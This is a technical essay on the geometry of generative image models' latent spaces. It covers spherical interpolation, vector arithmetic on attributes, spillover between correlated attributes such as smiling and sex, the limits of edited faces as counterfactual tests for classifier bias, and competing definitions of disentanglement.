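That figure of 10 comes from the prior. The squared length of a standard Gaussian code with 100 entries is the sum of 100 squared entries, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 2. It therefore averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, which gives a length of about 10 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all codes therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the volume near it is so small that a random draw practically never lands there.

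Two independent codes are also nearly at right angles. Their dot product averages zero with a standard deviation of 10, which is small next to their squared lengths of 100. By Pythagoras, their midpoint has a length of about $\sqrt{100 + 100}/2 \approx 7.1$. This is four standard deviations too short, so a straight line between two ordinary codes passes through a region that training hardly ever covered. For this reason White recommended spherical interpolation in 2016, which follows an arc instead:

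$$\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; \mu) = \frac{\sin((1-\mu)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_1 + \frac{\sin(\mu\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_2$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the codes and $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1. When the codes are at right angles, each has a weight of 0.71 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, which restores the blended code's length to 10. In White's examples from a DCGAN, the pictures halfway along the straight line were weak and those halfway along the arc were not.

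That DCGAN had a uniform prior, with each entry between −1 and 1. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak, 2018) derives a typical length of $\sqrt{d/3}$ for vectors drawn from such a prior in $d$ dimensions. With 100 dimensions, this is 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so a midpoint with a length of 4.1 is more than six standard deviations too short. The midpoint still lies inside the cube from which the prior draws, where every point is equally likely.

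Changing the prior does not easily solve this. If midpoints had the same distribution as the codes, averages of 4, 8 or 16 codes would too. But for any prior with a finite mean, such averages converge to a single point as more codes are included. Leśniak and colleagues therefore tried the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Midpoints then follow the prior, but some codes are so far from the centre that the generator fails on them.

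A code of the wrong length can still give a good picture. Leśniak and colleagues found that a DCGAN trained on CelebA made sensible images even from codes near the origin, contrary to earlier reports. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model whose latent code is the noise from which generation starts, is much more sensitive to code length. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) inverted photographs from 50 object classes into latent codes and formed 1,250 pairs within classes. A classifier recognised the class in 3.9 percent of the images made along straight lines between the codes and in 64.6 percent of those made by spherical interpolation.

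The number of dimensions probably contributes to this difference. The likelihoods that Bodin and colleagues report imply codes with 36,864 entries, which have a typical length of 192. The standard deviation of the length is still about 0.7, so a midpoint is about 80 standard deviations below the typical length. The two models also differ in design, so dimensionality may not be the whole explanation.

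### Why averages of three worked

By the same reasoning, a weighted sum of independent codes with mean zero has a typical length $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$ times that of a single code, where $w_k$ are the weights. In $A - B + C$ the weights are 1, −1 and 1, so their squares add up to 3, and single codes of length 10 give a sum of length 17.3. An average of three codes has a length of only $10/\sqrt{3} \approx 5.8$. Combining three such averages as $A - B + C$ multiplies this by $\sqrt{3}$ and gives 10, the length on which the generator was trained, which happens only when each average contains three codes.

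The match also holds for the uniform prior that Radford and colleagues used. If the entries of their codes ran from −1 to 1, summing three single codes also pushed a third of the entries outside the range used in training, compared with only about 8 percent for a sum of three averages.

The length of the sum could therefore explain why their arithmetic was unstable with single codes and stable with averages of three. Averaging also cancels accidental features such as hair, which could explain the difference too. Their experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

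A test could separate the two explanations by changing length and accidental features one at a time. Dividing a sum of single codes by $\sqrt{3}$ corrects its length but leaves the accidental features in. Multiplying a sum of averages by $\sqrt{3}$ makes it too long but keeps the cancellation from averaging. If length was the problem, the shortened sum of single codes should work and the lengthened sum of averages should fail. If accidental features were the problem, the reverse should happen. Averages of 30 codes would provide another check, because they cancel far more of the accidental features but give a sum with a length of only 3.2.

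In *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017), Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues had already listed this arithmetic among the operations that produce codes that no longer follow the prior. For a Gaussian prior, they correct this by dividing the sum by $\sqrt{3}$. For a uniform prior, they pass each entry through a function that makes the distribution of the sums uniform again while changing the entries as little as possible on average.

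Bodin and colleagues extended the Gaussian correction to codes with any mean $m$ and any weights:

$$z = \left(1 - \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\right) m + \frac{1}{\sqrt{b}} \sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad a = \sum_k w_k, \quad b = \sum_k w_k^2$$

When $m = 0$, this is division by $\sqrt{b}$. Otherwise the sum of the weights, $a$, matters too. $A - B + C$ has $a = 1$ and keeps the mean unchanged, whereas adding two codes doubles it. This may be why differences between identity codes worked in *Adapters as Data* and sums did not.

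Bodin and colleagues also averaged the codes of 3 to 25 photographs of the same class, which is close to one half of the proposed test. The classifier recognised the class in 0.3 percent of the images made from plain averages, 44.6 percent when they stretched the same averages to the usual length, and 46.3 percent when they used their own formula. Accidental features had cancelled equally in all three cases, so the wrong length was enough to ruin the images. But these averages were too short, while the 2015 sums were too long, and a DCGAN seems to be more tolerant of wrong lengths, so the result makes the length explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

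The later practice of adding a direction to a single code largely avoids the problem. In the simple Gaussian model, the difference between the averages of two very large groups has length 1.6, so adding it to an ordinary code of length 10 increases the length only to about 10.1.

A code of the right length can still fail. Bodin and colleagues gave two large image models a code of the most likely length whose entries were all equal, and neither model produced a proper image. They therefore recommend testing whether a code's entries look like a Gaussian sample. Many codes obtained by inverting photographs fail this test even though they reproduce the photographs well, and interpolations between such codes were often poor. Someone editing a real photograph may therefore start from an abnormal code and see no sign of it in the reconstruction.

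### How far a straight edit can go

A step along one attribute direction can also give a code of ordinary length that lies unusually far from the attribute's boundary. In the 512-dimensional space of Progressive GAN, codes have a length of about 22.6. Starting at the boundary, a step of 5 along $n$ raises this to about 23.2, an increase of less than one standard deviation. But the code is now at a distance of 5 from the boundary, and according to Shen and colleagues, fewer than one random code in a million lies that far away.

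"Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing" describes a distance effect. Near the boundary between male and female faces, moving a code along the gender direction changed the gender and kept the rest of the face. Further out, the pictures no longer looked like the same person, and they eventually approached one extreme face. An edit moves the starting code $z$ a distance $\alpha$ along the gender direction $n$. As $\alpha$ grows, the edited code $z + \alpha n$ points closer to the direction of $n$, and $z$ makes up a smaller share of it.

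This effect could occur because the code has left the region that training covered, or because the attribute follows a curve that the straight line gradually leaves. Shen and colleagues raise the first possibility when they note that such extreme codes are almost never sampled, but in their conclusion they blame the linear assumption and suggest nonlinear edits.

Their comparison of StyleGAN's two latent spaces, Z and W, partly favours curved paths over straight ones, though the evidence is a few example faces. Close to the boundary, edits in both spaces worked about equally well. Over long distances, turning the head in Z also changed the skin colour, while edits in W were more robust. The same generator made both sets of pictures, so it could turn the head without changing the skin. A straight line in W corresponds to a curved path in Z, as long as the mapping network can produce the codes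 along it, and the straight path in Z gave worse results.

Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, tested flat boundaries for 40 face attributes in W+, an extension of W with a separate vector of 512 numbers for each of 18 layers of StyleGAN2. Their linear SVMs had an average accuracy of 83.4 percent, with a range of 63.5 to 97.9. They then trained an invertible nonlinear map from W+ to a new space, intended to make flat boundaries fit better, and the average rose to 91.3 percent. This suggests that many of the boundaries in W+ are curved. However, they trained the map with attribute labels from the same collection of photographs, so some of the gain may reflect a close fit to those labels.

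A straight edit in the new space becomes a curved one in W+. In Shukor and colleagues' examples, it separated gender better from make-up and beards and kept the person more recognisable. For these edits, however, they had added a training term that explicitly rewarded keeping the identity, so the improvement can't be attributed to the curve alone.

### Recomputing the direction on the way

An editor can also choose a new direction at every step. In 2022, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, did this for properties that need many numbers to describe, such as a person's identity. Suppose the hairstyle should change and the identity should stay. At the current code they compute two Jacobians, $J_c$ for the features that should change and $J_f$ for those that should stay fixed. They then look for the small step $\delta z$ that solves

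$$\max_{\delta z}\; \lVert J_c\, \delta z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J_f\, \delta z \rVert^2 \approx 0$$

The method first finds the directions that hardly affect the identity and then, among these, the ones that change the hair most. After each step, it repeats the calculation at the new code and continues in the allowed direction closest to the previous one. Each step relies only on local additivity, and the steps together form a curve.

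They compared these curves with straight paths that kept the first direction throughout, using 50 random faces, six paths per face and four steps per path. They measured the change in identity with a face recognition network. The curved paths changed the hair and the shape of the face about as much as the straight ones but altered the identity less. The codes that produce one person's face seem to lie on a curved surface, which a straight line gradually leaves.

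For age, head pose, smiling and gender, the advantage disappeared. Ordinary fixed directions did about as well in most of the examples, and the recomputed ones failed more often, especially for gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that gender changes so little around most faces that noise outweighs its local gradient. A direction computed from thousands of faces avoids this problem because it depends on where men and women lie in the latent space as a whole. Using it also takes much less computation, since recomputing a direction requires generating 513 images per step, which took 15 to 50 seconds for faces on their hardware.

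### Measured curvature

Another line of research measures the shape of the latent space without reference to any attribute. It defines the length of a path by how much the image changes along it:

$$L = \int_0^1 \lVert J(\gamma(t))\, \dot{\gamma}(t) \rVert \, dt$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the code at time $t$ and $\dot{\gamma}(t)$ is its velocity. The path-length measure Karras and colleagues introduced with StyleGAN also adds up image changes along a path. A geodesic is a path that no small detour can shorten. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg argued in *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) that geodesics are generally not straight lines in the latent space, and that ordinary distances between codes are therefore misleading.

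*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) compares straight lines in latent space with geodesics, the shortest paths along the surface a model learns. For a small VAE trained on a saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic between two distant points was about 35 percent shorter than the path traced by a straight line in latent space. For VAEs with 32-dimensional latent codes, trained on CelebA faces and on photographs of house numbers, the difference was much smaller and the measured curvature was close to zero.

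They also repeated the face arithmetic along geodesics, carrying the change from a closed to an open mouth along the curved surface to another face and applying it there. The results looked almost the same as those of plain addition. This is fairly direct evidence that straight lines were adequate for that edit in that model, but it comes from example pictures and a single VAE design.

Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, found larger deviations in a VAE trained on four handwritten digits, with two-entry codes. From 1,000 random codes, they drew straight lines in the direction in which the image changed fastest, then searched for shorter curves between the same endpoints. The curves were 10.2 percent shorter on average, though the reduction varied widely across the latent space. They chose these lines as a worst case, so typical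 lines probably deviate less, but their search did not always find the shortest curve, so the true reductions may be larger.

The direction of fastest change also varied across their latent space, whereas Wang and Ponce, in *A Geometric Analysis of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications* (2021), had found it to be similar at different positions in the models they studied. The results probably differ partly because four digits share a plane in the small VAE, so a straight line between two of them may cross a third.

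A generator can have low curvature without being linear. Shao and colleagues give the example of a rolled-up sheet of paper, which bends through space but is still flat, because rolling does not change distances within the sheet. Even when the surface is flat, straight lines in the latent space may not be geodesics. The generator $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1^3 + z_1,\; z_2)$ covers a flat plane but turns a diagonal line into a curve. The direct comparison of paths is therefore better evidence for straight edits than the curvature figure.

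The answer also depends on how one measures change in the image. When Michelis and Becker measured changes in a digit classifier's output instead of pixels, the shortest paths passed through as few digits as possible. Shukor and colleagues used a measure closer to human perception and asked which of two faces was more similar to a third. Straight-line distance in W+ gave the right answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

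Even perfectly straight paths in pixel space would not explain the smiling man. If a generator's pixels were an exactly linear function of its latent vector, every straight line in latent space would be a geodesic, but adding a smile vector would add the same pattern to every picture, as in the failed pixel arithmetic of 2015. For one smile vector to work on many faces, the generator has to change different pixels in each face, so it cannot be linear.

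## Correlated attributes and what a direction carries along

Moving along an attribute direction often changes a second attribute too when the two are correlated in the training images. A direction computed from labelled examples captures every average difference between images with the attribute and images without it, not just the labelled one. If women make up a larger share of the smiling people in a collection than of the unsmiling ones, the smile vector points partly towards women.

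### Smiling men in CelebA

In 2016 White ran an online service that automatically added smiles to photographs or removed them, and noticed that removing a smile also made the face more masculine. The labels of CelebA, the collection behind the smile vector, explain why:

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

By these figures, about 40 percent of the men smile and 53 percent of the women. Suppose that the effects of smiling and sex on the code simply add. The average code of each of the four groups is then $c + s\,a + m\,b$, where $s$ is 1 for smiling people, $m$ is 1 for men, $a$ is the pure smile vector and $b$ the pure male vector. Subtracting the average code of the unsmiling from that of the smiling gives

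$$v = a + \left(\frac{17}{48} - \frac{25}{52}\right) b \approx a - 0.127\, b$$

Subtracting $v$ to remove a smile also adds $0.127\,b$, about an eighth of the change from an average woman to an average man. This agrees with what White saw, at least in direction. We can't tell from the calculation whether viewers would notice a shift of this size, but an edit at double strength would add about a quarter. By the same table, the uncorrected male vector contains $-0.130\,a$, so making a face more masculine also removes some of its smile.

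White corrected this by repeating some of the photographs when averaging. Counting every smiling man about 1.8 times and every unsmiling man about 1.1 times makes men half of each group. The coefficient of $b$ is then $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, so $v = a$. In White's example, the corrected vector removed the smile without changing the sex of the face.

Balancing removes the term in $b$ even if the attributes' effects do not add. If men smile differently from women, the average code of smiling men contains an extra vector $d$, and the balanced smile vector is $a + \tfrac12 d$, halfway between a woman's smile, $a$, and a man's, $a + d$.

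White also balanced smiling against an open mouth. In CelebA, 48 percent of the faces are smiling. About 75 percent of those have open mouths, compared with 23 percent of the faces that are not smiling, so the plain smile vector contains about 0.52 of the open-mouth vector. After balancing, White could add a smile and open the mouth separately. Many smiles do open the mouth, so the correlation is not an accident of which faces are in the dataset, and an editor may prefer to keep it.

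### Correlations that nobody labelled

With more attributes, the additive calculation becomes

$$v = a + \sum_k \big(p_k^{+} - p_k^{-}\big)\, b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the vector of another attribute $k$, and $p_k^{+}$ and $p_k^{-}$ are its frequencies among the pictures with and without the target attribute. Balancing sets a bracket to zero only if somebody has labelled attribute $k$. White therefore could not use it to stop the label-based blur vector from brightening pictures, because CelebA has no brightness label to balance.

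With White's artificially blurred copies, all the bracketed terms are zero, including those for attributes nobody has thought of, except for properties that the filter itself changes. The method needs a program that adds the attribute and changes nothing else. A blur filter comes close, but a generative editor that adds smiles may not, since it may have correlations of its own.

### The same correlations inside a GAN

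Shen and colleagues looked for such correlations in a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. They used classifiers to find attribute directions in Z, then compared the inner products between those directions with the correlations between attribute scores in 500,000 generated faces.

| Pair of attributes | Inner product of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
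|---|---|---|
| Old age and male sex | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Old age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Male sex and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

For pairs involving head pose or smiling, every value was between −0.10 and 0.10. In their extended study, Shen and colleagues also analyzed the real training photographs and found correlations very close to those in the generated faces.

Their linear model explains why the two columns are similar. If each score is $s_i = \lambda_i\,(n_i \cdot z)$ and $z$ is a standard Gaussian code, then

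$$\text{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j\, (n_i \cdot n_j), \qquad \text{Corr}(s_i, s_j) = n_i \cdot n_j$$

The prior's dimensions are uncorrelated, so a generator whose attribute scores are linear in Z can reproduce the many old men with glasses in its training pictures only if its "old", "male" and "glasses" directions form acute angles with each other. If the directions were at right angles, the old people it generates would wear glasses no more often than the young ones, and its pictures would match the training data less well. White's stray 0.127 came from the sample used to compute the vector. In Progressive GAN, by contrast, even a perfectly measured glasses direction would point partly towards "male".

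### Projecting the second attribute out

To add glasses without changing the sex of the face, Shen and colleagues subtract part of one direction from the other. Let $n_1$ be the glasses direction and $n_2$ the male direction, both of length one. We want a vector $d = n_1 - c\,n_2$ that is at right angles to $n_2$. This requires $d \cdot n_2 = n_1 \cdot n_2 - c = 0$, so $c = n_1 \cdot n_2$ and

$$d = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

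Moving a code along $d$ leaves $n_2 \cdot z$ unchanged, so the code stays the same distance from the boundary between male and female faces. The edit is a little weaker, because a unit step along $d$ changes the glasses score by only $\sqrt{1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)^2}$ times as much as a unit step along $n_1$, or 0.85 times for an inner product of 0.52. Holding several attributes fixed requires subtracting the projection onto the subspace that their directions span. If those directions are not at right angles, subtracting the projections one by one can reintroduce a component along an earlier attribute's direction.

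Projection guarantees that $n_2 \cdot z$ stays constant, but the face's apparent sex stays the same only to the extent that this value determines it. Projecting out an attribute also requires having a direction for it.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) compared projection with balancing in *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls*. They generated a million faces with Progressive GAN, labelled them with a classifier and discarded uncertain cases. In a random sample, most of the faces with glasses were old men and most of those without were young women. For the balanced version, they selected 1,000 faces with roughly equal numbers of every combination of glasses, sex, smile and age, then subtracted the average code of the faces without glasses from the average code of those with glasses. The table gives the change in each score after an edit that adds glasses.

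| Glasses direction | Glasses | Male | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a random sample | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| The same, after projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means on a balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Both remedies removed most of the spillover, but balancing removed slightly more and kept more of the intended effect. Projection would have brought the last two columns to zero if the linear model held exactly and the directions were free of error.

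Balancing on yes-or-no labels leaves some spillover even in the linear model, because the labels ignore degree. Among the women in a balanced sample, those with glasses still look a little more masculine on average than those without. For two attributes with an inner product of 0.5 and equally sensitive scores, I calculate that balancing reduces the spillover from 0.5 to 0.2 per unit of intended change. Doubinsky and colleagues' figures fall from 0.87 to 0.22. Balancing also needs examples of every combination of attributes, so a generator that rarely produces young women with glasses must produce many faces to yield enough of them.

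*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* treats the same problem as a fault of the classifier.

That 2024 paper points out that when smiling and male sex are correlated in the data, a regularised linear classifier learns a tilted boundary, so moving along the boundary's normal changes both attributes.

### Right angles without independence

The linear model also predicts the size of each spillover, which should equal the inner product times the change that an equal step along the second attribute's own direction would produce. This explains the asymmetry between age and glasses in Progressive GAN, which the angle alone could not. The glasses edit raised the glasses score by 0.24, and the age edit raised the age score by 0.50. With an inner product of 0.38, the age edit should raise the glasses score by 0.09, and the glasses edit should raise the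 age score by 0.19. Shen and colleagues measured 0.08 and 0.19.

This explanation fails in StyleGAN's W space. Almost all the directions there were at right angles to each other, so the predicted spillover is close to zero. But the age edit raised the glasses score by 0.20, about half of the 0.41 increase from the glasses edit itself. The glasses edit raised the age score by 0.09, a sixth of the 0.54 increase from the age edit. The asymmetry therefore remains after allowing for how strongly each score responds to its own edit. Projection cannot remove this spillover, because the directions share almost no component to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN learned an age direction that already includes glasses, even though it is at right angles to the separate glasses direction.

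A two-dimensional example shows how one attribute can affect another even when their directions are orthogonal. Let the age score be $x$ and the glasses score be $y + x^2 - 1$, with codes spread evenly around the origin. The glasses boundary is symmetric in $x$, so the best flat approximation to it has a normal along $y$, orthogonal to the age direction. Moving along $y$ never changes the age score, but moving along $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the glasses score by 4. The example is not a model of StyleGAN, since it would also put glasses on very young faces.

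Measurement error may also contribute. In 512 dimensions, independent errors make the angle between two estimated directions closer to 90 degrees than the angle between the true directions.

In W, a right angle does not even imply that two attributes are uncorrelated among the generated faces. If the codes have covariance $\Sigma$ and the scores are linear, the correlation is

$$\frac{n_1^{\top} \Sigma\, n_2}{\sqrt{(n_1^{\top} \Sigma\, n_1)(n_2^{\top} \Sigma\, n_2)}}$$

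which can be large when $n_1 \cdot n_2 = 0$. The mapping network can place many codes where old age and glasses meet without tilting either direction. This could be why the inner products in W no longer matched the correlations in the training photographs.

### Combinations missing from the data

If two attribute scores are linear in a Gaussian code, non-orthogonal directions can make some combinations of the attributes rarer, but every pair of scores remains possible unless the directions are parallel. If the unit directions have an inner product of 0.5 and both boundaries pass through the origin, a third of all faces would still have exactly one of the two attributes.

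In 2018, Karras and colleagues considered what happens when a combination of attributes is missing from the training set. In their example, the two factors of variation are masculinity and hair length, and the training set has no long-haired men. The prior in Z has no gap where those men would be, and the generator has to turn every code into a face that could have come from the training set. It therefore leaves no region for long-haired men and spreads the neighbouring faces over the space. This curves the lines of constant hair length in Z, so a straight path from a long-haired woman towards masculinity crosses them, and the hair gets shorter.

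W need not follow the prior, so the mapping network can leave the corner empty and undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues expected training to encourage this because realistic faces should be easier to generate from a less tangled code. Their measurements suggest that W is less tangled than the input space. But a straight edit in W can enter the empty corner, where the mapping network puts no codes and the generator has therefore not been trained.

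The argument rests on a drawing rather than an experiment, and few combinations of attributes are completely absent from large collections of photographs. The argument still explains why results from artificial datasets can mislead. As Karras and colleagues note, such datasets usually contain every combination equally often, so the problem never arises.

### Data, model and world

The correlation between age and glasses in CelebA is a property of the photographs in the dataset, and it would change with different photographs. How much an age edit adds glasses depends on the generator and the direction. Both are separate from the causal relation between age and glasses in the world. Ageing makes many people need glasses, and the effect does not run the other way.

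An age edit that adds glasses could be a reasonable forecast of how someone will look, whereas a glasses edit that adds wrinkles is wrong. In StyleGAN's W space, editing age affected glasses more than editing glasses affected age, but Progressive GAN had the opposite asymmetry, so the W results are weak evidence that StyleGAN had learned which attribute causes the other. A set of photographs records only which attributes occur together. The same frequencies are compatible with an effect in either direction or with a common cause, so training on them cannot establish the causal direction without further assumptions.

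This matters most when researchers use edited faces as counterfactuals, pictures of how a person would look if one thing about them were different. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a counterfactual image as one in which the chosen attribute changes and everything not caused by it stays the same. A latent direction also changes features that are merely correlated with the attribute in the direction's examples and the generator.

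### Edited faces as tests for bias

To test whether a classifier treats groups differently, researchers usually compare its error rates on photographs of each group. The photographs may also differ in hair, age or lighting, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of a difference in error rates. Latent edits seem to offer a controlled experiment, in which the researcher changes one attribute of a face and records how the classifier's output changes.

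*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) tested a smile classifier in this way. It computed a direction for each CelebA attribute from 800 codes with the attribute and 800 without it, then measured how the smile score changed along directions such as heavy make-up and youth. White's figures show that an uncorrected male vector from CelebA also removes some of the smile. Even a perfect smile classifier would therefore give lower scores along that vector, and this correct response would look like bias.

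In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked people to label 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2, because a classifier's own biases would have affected the directions. They then made each direction orthogonal to the others. In their examples, this stopped edits that shortened the hair from also making faces more masculine. From each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People also labelled all the edited faces, and the study used these labels as ground truth instead of the intended edits.

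Balakrishnan and colleagues used the generated faces to test two gender classifiers. On portraits of Scandinavian and African members of parliament, both classifiers made far more errors with dark-skinned women than with other groups. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all mattered. The researchers attribute the difference to a correlation between hair length and skin colour in the portraits, where almost no light-skinned women have short hair. In their view, the effect earlier attributed to dark skin was due to short hair.

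That conclusion depends on what else the edits changed. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which may be why long-haired men did not cause more errors. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Nobody had labelled earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them, and a classifier that used them would have done better on dark-skinned women. So the finding that skin colour hardly matters is less secure than the finding that hair length matters.

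Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected for the labelled attributes by regressing the classifier's errors on all of them. They list three conditions for interpreting the coefficients causally: the model must fit, it must include every relevant attribute, and it must exclude attributes that the one under study influences. The last condition is hard to meet for gender. Their regression includes beards and make-up, which depend partly on gender, so the gender coefficient excludes any effect that gender has through them.

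*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) also used edits to correct bias. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, they moved GAN codes to create training data balanced across protected attributes such as gender. If these edits also change other attributes, the new data are balanced by label but may still contain the correlations that the balancing was meant to remove.

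Spillover can also lead researchers to trace a model's errors to the wrong attribute. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, showed this with programs that draw coloured shapes. In a deliberately faulty program, changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, enlarging it by 30 percent for one style and shrinking it by 21 percent for another. Compared with the correct program, the faulty one raised a statistic for how strongly a vision model's errors depended on style from 2.4 to 7.1, and lowered the one for size from 11.4 to 3.6. A researcher with only the faulty program would have concluded that style mattered more than size. Sarkar could recognise the fault by comparing the two programs, but nobody has a correct program for faces.

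Newer editors still have this problem. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that standard tools often change clothing or background when asked to alter a smile, eye colour or hair. Rare combinations are especially difficult. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two methods for adding a beard to female faces, a combination that hardly occurs in CelebA. One changed the classifier's decision in 75 percent of cases, but did so by pasting on hair with visible flaws. The other suppressed the edit and left the face largely unchanged. In a bias test, the flaws could affect the classifier's decision, and the suppressed edit would make the classifier seem insensitive to beards.

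Naming the unwanted correlation in advance helps. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) built a training set in which one sex made up 10 percent of the people with one hair colour and 60 percent of the rest. A person had to choose hair colour as the attribute to correct. The method then generated faces of a chosen sex, aiming for the mix of hair colours in the whole population, and its pictures came 40 to 50 percent closer to that target than uncorrected ones.

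Jung and colleagues relied on human checking instead. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, and asked five people to judge each result. A total of 230 of the 720 edited pairs from CelebA passed, as did 144 of the 632 from another collection. The model tended to remove make-up when it made a face less feminine. Jung and colleagues allowed make-up to change, although it is not a sex characteristic, to avoid rejecting all those pairs. Tests with these pairs therefore measure the combined effect of sex and make-up.

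Even a clean counterfactual test misses some unequal treatment. Jung and colleagues trained a classifier of blond hair to give the same answer for both pictures in a counterfactual pair. The share of pairs with different answers fell from 10.3 to 2.5 percent, but among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between the classifier's answers for men and women rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. They attribute this to traits such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but are not caused by the facial features that the editor changes. A good edit leaves hair length unchanged, so a classifier that relies on hair length can pass the test and still make different errors for men and women.

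## Disentanglement and how it differs from having directions

With enough balancing or projection, an editor can get a glasses vector that changes little besides the glasses. Many people would then call the latent space disentangled. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, similarly defines disentanglement as learning or identifying directions that each control only one factor of variation. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes codes in StyleGAN's W as encoding disentangled attributes, then uses a linear SVM to find a beard vector there.

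Most formal definitions of disentanglement require more than a clean glasses vector, which is evidence about a single direction, because they concern how the whole representation divides up the factors. Researchers had not settled on one definition by 2020, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). In this section, a "working vector" for an attribute is one that changes it by the same amount from every starting code and changes no other attribute. We can then compare definitions by whether each one guarantees working vectors and whether having working vectors is enough to satisfy it.

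### One coordinate or one subspace per factor

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) gives the strictest definition. The ideal code lists the factors, in any order and on any scale, and extra entries carry no information. For two factors, smile $s$ and glasses $g$, the code $(3g, -s)$ qualifies. A code that meets this definition must have working vectors, because adding to a factor's entry changes only that factor.

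Having a direction for each factor does not make a code disentangled. In the code $(s+g,\; s-g)$, where $s$ is the smile and $g$ the glasses, adding $(1, 1)$ raises $s$ by one and leaves $g$ unchanged, while adding $(1, -1)$ raises $g$ by one and leaves $s$ unchanged. Both directions work from every starting point, yet each entry of the code mixes the two factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, pictures alone cannot determine which such code is the right one.

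Karras and colleagues use a definition that does not depend on the choice of axes. They describe the common goal of disentanglement as a latent space made up of linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents), each controlling one factor. The code $(s+g, s-g)$ meets this definition because $s$ varies along one diagonal and $g$ along the other.

Working vectors are still not enough for disentanglement, because they may cover only part of the space. Suppose that $s = z_1 + z_3^2$ measures the smile and $g = z_2 + z_3^2$ measures the glasses. A step along $z_1$ changes only the smile and a step along $z_2$ changes only the glasses, but any step that changes $z_3$ usually alters both. No choice of subspaces removes this mixing. Editors typically have vectors for a handful of attributes in a 512-dimensional space, so most of the space could behave like $z_3$. Working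 vectors that together span the whole space do satisfy the definition.

Disentanglement also does not require consistent direction vectors if a factor's subspace can have more than one dimension. Suppose a plane in the latent space controls the direction an object faces, with the angle $\theta$ stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A quarter turn from 0 degrees requires adding $(-1, 1)$, while a quarter turn from 90 degrees requires adding $(-1, -1)$. The plane controls a single factor, but no fixed vector produces a quarter turn from every starting angle. Karras and colleagues expected a sufficiently disentangled space to have consistent direction vectors. That is reasonable for a factor that changes steadily along a line, but it does not hold for angles.

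### Symmetry groups

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations of the world instead of a list of factors. In its example, an object moves horizontally or vertically on a grid and changes colour around a circle of hues. When it moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. These transformations form a group, which roughly means that one can combine and undo them. The group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

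Let $f$ turn a state $u$ of this world into a vector. The representation is disentangled with respect to the split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation $a$ of the world has a counterpart that acts on the vectors.
2. Transforming the state and then encoding it gives the same vector as encoding it first and then transforming: $f(a \cdot u) = a \cdot f(u)$.
3. The vector space splits into parts, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

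A part can have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes. A stricter version, the linear disentangled representation, also requires each transformation to act on the vectors by matrix multiplication.

Latent arithmetic fits this stricter version badly. Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE variant on pictures of the grid, and it learned approximately to encode position and colour as three separate numbers. A step to the right then adds a fixed vector. They point out that adding a vector is not a linear action, because it moves the zero vector, which a matrix always leaves in place. Their linear solution places the positions on a circle, so each step is a rotation. An attribute can therefore be linearly encoded, meaning it has a common direction, without being linearly disentangled.

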